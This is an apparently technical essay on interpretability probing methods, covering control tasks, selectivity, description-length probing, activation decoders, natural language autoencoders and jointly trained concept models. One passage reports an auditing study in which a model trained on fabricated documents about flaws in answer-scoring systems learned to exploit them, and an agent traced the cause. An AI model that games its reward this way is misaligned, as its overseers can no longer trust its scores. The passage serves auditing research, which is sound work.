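Choosing the more selective probe can also mean giving up accuracy. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, and an MLP scored 92.3% while a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%. On the control task, which assigned each word a fixed target (itself, the first word or the last word), the MLP scored 93.0%. Its selectivity was therefore −0.7, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear probe. The MLP's extra 3.3 points of accuracy could come from structure that the simpler probe can't extract or from memorising words.

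Selectivity varies a lot between set-ups. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used an MLP on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 17 tags. It scored 96% on the real tags and 63% on random ones, a selectivity of 33 points. They trained it for the same number of steps on both, which may have raised the selectivity because random tags take longer to learn.

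### Control tasks for feature vectors

The equivalent control for a reconstruction head is to give each word another word's feature vector. Moving whole vectors preserves each feature's distribution and the correlations between features. Drawing the 22 entries separately would preserve only the distributions. It would create combinations that never occur in the real data, such as a comma that is also a verb, and make the control task harder than the real one. Common words count for more in the average, so the researcher should draw the vectors in proportion to how often they occur in the text, as Hewitt and Liang did with tags. The researcher then trains the same head in the same way on these targets and subtracts the resulting R² for each feature from the R² on the true feature.

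With 40 words and 128 dimensions, both R² values would be close to 1 for any feature that the word determines, even with a linear probe. A selectivity near zero would then show only that the vocabulary is too small for the test. Splitting the data by word, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did, works better, because a memorised table has no entry for a word the head hasn't seen. If a head trained on "bad" and "terrible" gives the right features for "awful", the hidden states of these words must have something in common. But this test needs many more than 40 words to be reliable.

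Features that depend on context need a different shuffle. A researcher can shuffle the strength values among occurrences of "good", so that "very good" sometimes gets the strength of "slightly good". This keeps the average for each word but breaks the connection with context. A head that uses only the identity of the word will do equally well on the real and shuffled values.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied the same idea to position instead of word identity. They took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe on the hidden state could predict whether the insertion would lead to the right answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B over 25 tasks. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks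 a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing.) But hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurred.

Two controls were used to check how much of the probe's performance came from position. The first gave all states at the same position a single random label, and the probe's AUROC was 0.62. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate, and the AUROC was 0.55. Position therefore accounts for only a small part of the probe's performance. However, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B failed on a set of questions about causation, with an AUROC of 0.52 and a selectivity of −0.02 against the random labels.

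### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. The mutual information they want to estimate, between a property T and a representation R, is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A probe's cross-entropy on new data can't be lower, on average, than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. The more accurate the probe, the tighter the bound. Restricting the probe to make it selective only makes the estimate worse.

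This also answers the objection that the probe learned the task itself. Since processing can't add information, a probe can predict the property of new tokens only as well as the hidden states allow. If the hidden states were unrelated to the words, even the largest MLP would do no better than guessing. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They also question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since anyone who knows a language has memorised many words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task has no trained weights. It looks up the word's tag in the training set and guesses the most common tag if the word is new.

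They replace the random tags with a baseline that strips the context from each hidden state and keeps only the word. They call the difference in information between the hidden state and this baseline the gain. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. It beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the largest gain was about 12%.

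In Turkish, BERT's hidden states appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors. In theory that is impossible, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best on validation data, but that probe still failed to extract all the information. So the information that a probe finds depends on how easily it can be extracted, and the researchers accept that future work should define and measure ease of extraction.

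They argue that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language and nothing about the representation, because the sentence contains the same information as the representation. This is correct about information, but it doesn't justify drawing a conclusion about the language model from a low error. The gain is still the right quantity to report for a head. For Huang and Raza's head it would apparently be negative, because a table of words has a lower error than the head.

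### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property without restricting the probe. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block of tags without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total cost is

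L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K is the number of possible tags, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block. In the experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, up to 100%. A probe that finds a general rule early makes all the later blocks cheap. A probe that has to memorise word by word keeps paying for words it hasn't seen.

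Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data and a large MLP with two hidden layers. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

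On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags because they depend only on the word, while some real tags depend on context. The code length still shows that the real tags have more structure. A second method, which includes the probe's weights in the code length directly, gave similar results, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random tags on layer 1. The code lengths also changed little across ten sizes of probe, so researchers don't need to search for a selective probe.

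The same procedure works for a head trained with cross-entropy, after subtracting the floor for graded features. But it doesn't help when the experiment uses only 40 words. An ideal code needs only about 160 bits to describe any reordering of 40 feature vectors, which is negligible next to the 8,000 training sentences. A real head would need more, but it would see almost every word many times within a few hundred sentences.

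### Untrained models

Another baseline is a language model with the same architecture and random weights. It has learned nothing about language, so anything a head recovers from it comes from the input words, the architecture and the head's own training.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran this comparison on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. An MLP predicted parts of speech with 94.0% accuracy from the trained model and 47.9% from one with random weights. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6%, so the untrained model's score came mostly from the probe. In the control task, where each word had a random tag, the MLP still scored 45.7% on the untrained model, which suggests that it learned both the real and the random tags by recognising words and remembering their tags.

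On the trained model, the same MLP scored 69.6% on the random tags. This is a problem for selectivity as a measure of the probe, because Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe could learn a control task. Here the probe stayed the same and its score rose by 24 points. Training had evidently made GPT-2's words easier to tell apart. Hewitt and Liang's own results show a similar effect. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. They thought this might be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

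Li, Cotterell and Sachan noticed the problem when two baselines gave conflicting results for their own method. They had replaced the probe with a trained prefix, a set of extra vectors placed before the text to make GPT-2 output the tag. On the untrained model this scored 13.1%, barely above always guessing the most common tag, so the prefix seemed to learn very little by itself. But with the trained model, it had the highest control task score of their three methods, 74.5%, and so the lowest selectivity.

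The untrained baseline has the opposite weakness, because part of the MLP's 46-point improvement on real tags may come from easier word recognition rather than knowledge of grammar. The best comparison therefore uses all four scores, for real and random targets on trained and untrained models, though in a 40-word language all four errors could be close to zero.

### When the head is a language model

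Some recent decoders output sentences instead of a fixed list of features. *LatentQA* describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, using automatically generated questions and answers. In the paper's tests, this decoder outperformed probes at tasks such as uncovering hidden instructions. But a language model already has extensive knowledge before this training. If the decoder can work out the input text from the hidden states, it can answer many questions using the text and its own knowledge.

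Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. The LatentQA-style decoder for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average. The same language model, given the input text and no hidden states, also scored 64%. For Ministral 8B, the text-only score was 68% and the decoder's was 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states, then had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This approach scored 82% on the currency questions, compared with the decoder's 79%.

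Such questions can't show whether a decoder reads anything beyond the text, so the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. The decoder named a person's country of origin correctly 72% of the time when the details fitted the stereotypes suggested by the person's name, and 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people. It scored zero on every question when the people and their details were both entirely fictional. With hidden states from the model trained on shuffled details, the decoder's answers were closer to the original stereotypes than to the facts that the model had learned.

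The zeros are not conclusive, because the hidden states may not have contained the answers in an accessible form. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe scored only 18% to 38%. In a more direct, reverse test, the researchers taught the fictional facts to the decoder but not to the model under study. A faithful decoder should have found nothing, but this one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these answers would be lucky guesses, since there were few options.

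*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits the decoder's input to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned directions for each token. The encoder that selects these directions doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to the answer. With enough training, this system matched a LatentQA-style decoder on questions about what a model assumed about its user. A researcher can also check which directions were active behind each answer, but the decoder can still fill gaps from its own knowledge. In one example with a male user, the relevant directions corresponded to the names "Jeff" and "Luis", from which the decoder could infer "male" itself.

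### Reconstructing the hidden state from a description

Natural language autoencoders use no labels during their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance. The first model begins by learning to imitate summaries of the input text, but the main training provides no correct descriptions to memorise.

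A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the hidden state. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false description can do this too, just as a wrong nickname can pick out the right person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims in the descriptions throughout training. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

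*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the two abilities separately. On 40 conversations, each hidden state's description could always be picked out from descriptions of other hidden states. A harder test compared it with a fluent description of the same hidden state that contained one false claim. The paper predicted chance performance on this test, because reconstruction rewards only what distinguishes one hidden state from another, and it calls its main result "identification without discrimination".

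More training doesn't reliably fix this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that further training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but some later got worse.

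Reconstruction scores need a baseline as well. Hidden states from the same layer often resemble each other, so even a poor description can produce a vector fairly similar to the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore rescales the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. If the chance similarity is 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 is rescaled to 0.5.

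### Tests that the input text can't answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main tests of what the descriptions reveal. They also found that training a decoder to reproduce the text that led to a hidden state often prepared it to answer questions about as well as training it as an autoencoder did. This suggests that recovering the text is enough for much of what these tests measure.

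In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed questions to make this harder. A language model split another model's step-by-step reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The answer was meant to be one that the first part's text didn't reveal but its hidden states might. Training on such questions raised a decoder's overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where chance is 0. There is also some evidence that decoders do more than recover text. When asked why a model was about to reverse its reasoning, an earlier decoder scored 2.10 out of 5 using the hidden states of the last 50 tokens, more than the language model itself scored with the full text. On a set of narrower tasks, though, decoders trained for the purpose consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

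In another test, researchers train a model to know a secret word that never appears in its output, and a decoder has to find it. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Among the 19.4% of cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also found agreement between answers informative, but found that asking a decoder to rate its own confidence was useless. A decoder can't copy the secret word from the text, but it could guess the word from any hints there, so this test also needs a text-only comparison.

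The source of the information is similarly unclear in the autoencoders' most impressive result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate why a model behaved oddly. The model had been trained partly on fabricated documents about flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and it had learned to exploit those flaws. Using the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's hidden states, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data. The autoencoder hadn't seen the fabricated documents during its own training, but it started as a copy of the model and so inherited what the model had learned. The descriptions could therefore have come from the hidden states or from knowledge already in the autoencoder's weights.

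Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest separating these sources by using questions that the decoder and the model under study answer differently when given the same text. If the decoder switches to the other model's answer after receiving that model's hidden states, neither the text nor the decoder's own knowledge would easily explain the change.

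## Did joint training put the features into the hidden states?

Huang and Raza trained their reconstruction head and their language model together, and gave the model the feature vectors as input. Either choice could produce a low error, even if a model trained on text alone would not have encoded the features.

### The gradient that reaches the hidden state

The effect of joint training is easiest to derive for a linear head that ends in a sigmoid. Its scores are z = Wh + b and its predictions are ŝ = σ(z). For one feature, the derivative of the binary cross-entropy with respect to the prediction is (ŝ − s)/(ŝ(1 − ŝ)), and the derivative of the sigmoid is ŝ(1 − ŝ). Their product is ŝ − s. Each score depends on h through one row of W, so for F features the head adds this gradient at each token:

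λ ∂L_aux/∂h = (λ/F) Wᵀ(ŝ − s).

Joint training changes the hidden state h to make the head's predictions more accurate. Suppose the strength of "good" should be 0.8 and the head predicts 0.6. The optimiser changes the layers below so that h moves along the row of W for strength, which raises the prediction. If the rows of W are linearly independent, as 22 rows in 128 dimensions can be, the gradient with respect to h is zero only when every prediction is correct. An MLP head has a similar gradient, with its matrix of local derivatives in place of W.

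Joint training can put the features into the hidden states even if the head itself doesn't learn. Suppose a researcher fixes W at random values. The head's predictions would be useless on a frozen model, but in joint training the error still flows back through the random weights, and the layers below can learn to place each feature along the direction the head reads. A low error is then partly a sign that training reduced the quantity it was designed to reduce. It also shows that the model can compute the features from its input, since joint training can't teach it to predict labels for new text when those labels are unrelated to the input.

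The output layer of a language model changes the last hidden state in the same way. Its gradient is Eᵀ(p − y), where E holds the output vectors of the vocabulary, p is the predicted distribution and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. In Huang and Raza's model λ/F is 0.5/22, so an error on one feature has about 2% of the weight of an equal error in a token's probability. But p − y is close to zero wherever the next token is predictable, as "the" is after every verb in their sentences. At those positions, the reconstruction head's gradient may account for most of the change in the hidden state.

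A weaker head can change the model more. In the earlier example with "not good" and "not bad", a linear head can't recover the phrase's polarity from h₁ and h₂, so its error would persist until the layers below computed polarity and gave it its own direction. An MLP head can compute polarity itself, and once it has learned to, it sends almost no gradient back to those layers. To test whether head capacity has this effect, a researcher could train the same model with heads of several sizes, freeze each trained model and fit the same type of linear probe to each.

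### When changing the model is the aim

Joint training can change a model's hidden states, which is a problem for anyone auditing an existing model or studying what language modelling alone teaches. That change is the goal when building a readable model. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, used an auxiliary decoder this way to make a language model's text more coherent. They fine-tuned BART-base, whose encoder reads the text so far and whose decoder writes the continuation. They also trained a second decoder to describe the current situation, such as which doors in a text-adventure game were locked, from the encoder's hidden states. The descriptions were training targets and never inputs to the encoder, so the encoder had to work out the situation from the text.

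With 500 annotated examples, the method reduced coherence errors by 4% in the game and by 7% on a task about physically plausible stories. Training on 9,000 more sentences of plain text had a comparable effect. For unannotated text, Li and colleagues sampled possible descriptions and kept those that best fitted both the preceding text and the next sentence. Using the next sentence to choose a target is harmless here because the model never receives the description when it writes that sentence. They judged the method by the coherence of the output, which doesn't depend on how well the auxiliary decoder performs.

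Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard for calling a model interpretable by design. Its interpretable components must lie on the path to the prediction, so that modifying them directly alters the output. An auxiliary head fails this standard because it branches off the model, and deleting it after training changes no predictions. A concept bottleneck meets the standard by routing the prediction through named concepts. Gao and colleagues call the possible loss of capability an "alignment tax".

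### A direct route from input to head

In semantic fusion, the head may succeed without the model working out any features. Before the first layer, Huang and Raza convert each token's feature vector s into 128 numbers, u = W_s s, and combine these with e, the token's learned embedding:

h⁽⁰⁾ = e + (1 + g) ⊙ u.

Here ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication, and g is a gate whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and depend on both e and s. According to the paper, the gate learns to ignore the features where they don't help. It can't do this under the formula, which multiplies each entry of u by a number between 1 and 2.

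Each transformer layer then adds its output to its input through a residual connection, so the features can pass through all four layers largely intact. The paper's equations compare the head's output at position t with s_t, the vector that entered the model at that position, not with the features of the next token. If the embeddings leave some directions free for u and the gate is roughly constant, a linear head can undo W_s and recover the features even if the model has not learned that "good" is positive.

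The reported error of 0.0087 is high for a head that can copy the answers. Short training may be the reason, since six passes through 8,000 sentences in batches of 64 make only 750 updates. The last layer also has to predict the next token, which may displace some of the features.

A researcher could test for copying without retraining by giving the trained model the word "good" with the feature vector for "bad". If the head outputs negative sentiment, it is relying on the supplied features, and if it outputs positive sentiment, it is relying on the word.

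### Does the input reveal the punctuation?

Huang and Raza don't state whether their experiments used the optional increase in strength before an exclamation mark. With the increase, an adjective after "very" has a strength of 1.0 if the sentence ends in an exclamation mark and 0.8 otherwise. After "moderately" the values are 0.7 and 0.5, and after "slightly" they are 0.4 and 0.2. The model also receives the intensifier, so it could identify the exclamation mark one token early. The only exception is after "extremely", where the strength is already at the maximum and is the same for both endings.

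The published results suggest the model didn't make full use of such a clue. Suppose the four intensifiers are equally common before exclamation marks, and the fusion model predicts the mark perfectly after three of them and only matches the baseline after "extremely". Its cross-entropy on exclamation marks would then be a quarter of the baseline's 4.42 nats, or about 1.1. The actual figure was 2.88, which corresponds to a probability of about 6% for the mark.

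The loss on question marks also fell, from 3.95 to 2.91 nats. The adjustment could help there only by ruling out exclamation marks. The baseline gave exclamation marks a probability of about 1% even where they were correct, so something else probably contributed to the improvement.

These figures also weaken the explanation that both models had access to the token they were predicting. A model that could copy the next token should predict an exclamation mark about as well as "very", on which the baseline's cross-entropy was 0.003. The sentence generator may instead be less random than its description implies. Repeating the experiment without the adjustment and with a causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens, would remove both possible leaks.

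### Separating the causes

Four models are enough to separate the effect of the feature inputs from the effect of the head's gradient.

| | Head's gradient blocked | Head's gradient reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Head on a frozen baseline | Joint head without feature inputs |
| Text and feature vectors | Stop-gradient head | Joint head with feature inputs |

A stop-gradient head trains alongside the model, but its gradients don't update the model. In a model with feature inputs, the head measures how much of the supplied information the hidden states retain when the model is trained only on language modelling. Huang and Raza built the model in the bottom right. Their baseline belongs in the top left, but they didn't train a head on it.

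The table below lists several patterns the results could show. "Low" means an error well below that of predicting each word's average features, since otherwise the head may only be recognising words.

| Frozen baseline | Joint, text only | Stop-gradient, with features | Joint, with features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Language modelling produces the features unaided |
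| High | Low | High | Low | Joint training produces them from the text |
| High | High | Low | Low | The input supplies them and the model keeps them |
| High | High | High | Low | The input supplies them, but the model keeps them only because of the head's loss |

If only the frozen baseline has a high error, either joint training or the feature inputs would be enough on its own to lower it. The pattern could differ between features, so the comparison needs a separate error for each one. In Huang and Raza's data, the most informative feature is an adjective's strength, which a table of words can't supply.

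The comparison should also include unseen words. Semantic fusion's uniformizer is a loss that evens out the probabilities of adjectives with the same polarity, and it may already have trained the model on the six unseen adjectives. It appears to cover them, since one of its stated purposes is to keep them available for generation. The model uses the same vectors for input and output, so the loss would also change how it processes "awful" as input, based on the researchers' knowledge that the word is negative. A fair test would restrict the uniformizer to adjectives in the training sentences.

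Testing a feature left out of joint training would show whether the training affects more than the features it includes. A researcher could leave positive sentiment out of both the inputs and the head's targets, freeze the trained model and then fit a new head for positive sentiment. If this head did better than one fitted on the frozen baseline, training on the other features must have made positive sentiment easier to recover. The low, medium and high versions of the feature would have to be left out together, because any one of them reveals the other two.

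### Hiding part of the input

A related experiment outside language modelling used masking to prevent copying. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to imitate 30 textbook algorithms step by step. In depth-first search, which explores a graph one branch at a time, the state records each node's colour and when the search discovered and finished with the node. An encoder turns the state into vectors, and a second network uses them to predict the next state. The reconstruction head has to recover the current state from the encoder's vectors, so its targets are already in the input, as in semantic fusion.

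Adding the head and a more powerful encoder raised the average score on the CLRS benchmark from 83.63% to 87.11%. With the original linear encoder, the head brought only marginal gains on some tasks. Huang and colleagues also varied the weight of the reconstruction loss and found that scores on graph problems were stable at every value, including zero. Graph problems had shown some of the largest improvements, from 86.68% to 93.75%. Much of that gain therefore seems to come from the new encoder rather than reconstruction.

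They then set a random share of the state's values to zero and scored the head only on those values. The encoder can't copy the missing values, but it can infer some of them from the rest of the state. For example, a node that the search has discovered but not finished must be grey. The average score rose to 88.41%, although this may be slightly high because it uses the best of five masking rates.

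The same method would suit semantic fusion. A researcher could replace all the sentiment features of "good" with zeros and train the head to recover the true values. The model would then have to infer them from the word and its context. Zero would clearly mark a missing value, since the real sentiment features never fall below 0.74.

### Training a language model on 33,732 concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied joint training on a far larger scale. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters from the AI company Guide Labs. It learns by filling in hidden tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Before training it on 1.35 trillion tokens, they had another model label the text with 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Each label covers a chunk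 of about 110 tokens.

A concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The labelled part, k̂, is a sum of learned concept vectors, each weighted by how strongly a sigmoid head detects its concept in h. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so every token's score splits into the same three parts. Because ε is defined as the remainder, this split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless.

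It therefore matters how much of each prediction comes from ε. Madsen and colleagues define concept contribution as the share of the total, in absolute values, that comes from k̂ and û. It reached 0.876 in the finished base model. This measure counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it isn't the share that a person can read. In a smaller model, removing ε necessarily raised the contribution to 1, but it reduced capability enough that they kept ε.

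The training loss is

L = L_LM + λ_c L_concept + λ_r L_rec + λ_i L_indep.

L_rec trains û to match what the true labelled concepts leave unexplained, and L_indep discourages overlap between k̂ and û. Madsen and colleagues block the gradients of both before they reach the transformer, so of the three losses, only L_concept changes the hidden states. The labels never enter the transformer, which rules out the kind of copying that semantic fusion allows. But early in training, the true concepts replace the predicted ones between the transformer and the output layer, and the model gradually switches to its own predictions.

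Since a label doesn't specify which tokens express the concept, L_concept uses the probability that at least one hidden token in the chunk does:

k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t).

For a token with activation k_t, the gradient on the concept's score is k_t if the chunk lacks the concept and −k_t(1 − k_chunk)/k_chunk if the chunk has it. The gradient is therefore largest on the tokens where the concept is already most active. The concept loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, so with λ_c = 1, the value in the scaling experiments, and half of a chunk's tokens hidden, missing a concept completely has about 0.2% of the weight of missing one token completely. Unless the head's weights grow large, language modelling probably shapes the hidden states more than the concept loss does.

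Steerling-8B's published concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because, after rounding, it could be no better than a constant guess. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in a test on 597,000 chunks. If the training data are similar, giving every concept the same probability of 8/33,732 would produce a loss of about 0.0023, and using each concept's own frequency would produce a lower one.

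### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept module degrades language modelling, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, and diffusion models, each with and without the module. They describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, and Steerling-8B extends the range to 7.6 × 10²².

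Madsen and colleagues fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget as a power of compute. Adding concepts changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. Taken literally, these exponents mean that models with concepts improve faster as compute grows. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a handicap in the smallest models, where the concept module makes up as much as 89% of parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

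The fits also estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. For autoregressive models trained on the same text, this should be roughly the same with or without concepts, but the estimates were 1.19 and 1.86 nats. Their uncertainty intervals are wide and barely overlap. The experiments give no sign that concepts hurt performance more as models grow, but they don't measure the effect at 8 billion parameters precisely.

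Steerling-8B's benchmark results also don't show whether joint training put the features into the hidden states. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size averaged about 58% but used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also had different training data, so an identical model without the concept module would be a better comparison.

The concept metrics improved with compute for both kinds of model. Madsen and colleagues used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's results, first from compute alone and then from parameters and training tokens separately.

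| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

For concept alignment, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. The main training loss doesn't directly reward this match, so a score of 3.77 is better evidence of meaningful concepts than the concept loss is. The independence result is less clear. The loss was better than the prediction from compute, and Madsen and colleagues present it as better than predicted. But it was about two and a half times the value predicted by the other fit, which explained more of the variation among the small models.

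Before the last phase of training, the diffusion models' concept loss showed almost no trend with compute (R² = 0.014). After that phase, in which the models switched to their own concept predictions and the learning rate fell to zero, the R² was 0.65. To test how much of this improvement depends on joint training, one could train a linear probe for the same 33,732 concepts on the frozen hidden states of the models without a concept module. The probe would measure how well language modelling alone makes the concepts decodable at each scale.

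## What do linear probes on ordinary language models show?

If a linear probe on a frozen model has a low error, joint training can't be the explanation. The probe can also do little to compute the feature itself. If its error is low on words it wasn't trained on, the feature must vary along a direction in the hidden state, which a low error from an MLP head doesn't establish.

### What a direction adds

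Suppose a probe predicts positive sentiment as w · h + b, where w · h is the sum of the entries of the hidden state h weighted by the entries of w. The model's layers read h in a similar way. After h is rescaled, a unit in the next layer's MLP computes ReLU(v · h + c). Attention, which moves information between tokens, also starts by multiplying h by weight matrices. If v points in the same direction as w, the MLP unit responds to positive sentiment. So a feature that a linear probe can read is available to every later layer in a single step, though the layers may not use it.

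A direction also helps researchers trace where a feature comes from. Each part of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state, so h is the sum of the token's embedding e, the attention outputs a₁, a₂ and so on, and the MLP outputs m₁, m₂ and so on. The probe's score splits in the same way:

w · h = w · e + w · a₁ + w · m₁ + w · a₂ + w · m₂ + …

A researcher can read off how much each part contributed. The output of an MLP head can't be divided up like this.

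The direction a probe finds may reflect more than one feature. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) projected vectors for 360 words onto 32 axes in the hidden states, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The projections correlated highly with human ratings, and the angles between the axes predicted how strongly the ratings correlated with each other. If people tend to rate soft things as beautiful, a probe for softness could therefore do fairly well by detecting beauty.

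### The exclusive-or example

In the earlier example of "not good" and "not bad", an MLP recovered the phrase's polarity perfectly and a linear probe failed. The phrase is positive when exactly one of h₁ ("good") and h₂ ("not") is 1, a function that logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. For any weighted sum f(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b,

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1),

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. But the correct values add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so no choice of weights can work. If the four phrases are equally common, training with squared error or cross-entropy sets both weights to zero, and the probe does no better than a coin toss. (A person could place a threshold by hand that gets three of the four phrases right, but neither loss favours it.)

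There is a good case that the hidden state encodes the phrase's polarity. The hidden state fully determines polarity, and the MLP in the model's next layer could compute it as easily as the head did. A definition of "encode" that excludes polarity would therefore exclude information that the model can compute one layer later.

The case for no is that the hidden state records an adjective and a negation, and the head combined them. If a feature counts as encoded whenever an MLP can recover it, a hidden state encodes every function of its entries. Five binary entries allow about 4.3 billion different yes-or-no features, nearly all of no interest to anyone. A large enough MLP can compute them all, while a weighted sum with a threshold can compute only 94,572.

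The first answer is right about what information is available, and the second about what the model has computed so far. Claims that a model has learned human-readable features are usually about what it has computed, so they need the stricter test, a linear probe. If the next layer computes polarity and stores it in a new entry, a linear probe's error falls from 0.25 to zero between the two layers, which shows where the computation happened. An MLP head would have zero error at both layers, so it could not show this.

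*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains a linear probe and an MLP on each layer to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection. The comparison is meant to show whether the model encodes a property linearly or nonlinearly. The XOR example suggests that any performance gap between the probes could instead arise because the model encodes simpler features linearly and the MLP combines them.

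A linear probe can also read a feature that training didn't produce. Polarity equals h₁ + h₂ − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), so it is an exact weighted sum of h₁, h₂ and the output of one unit that responds only when both entries are 1. A wide layer with random weights will often contain units that serve the same purpose. A linear probe therefore needs an untrained model as a baseline, just as an MLP probe does.

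### Othello-GPT

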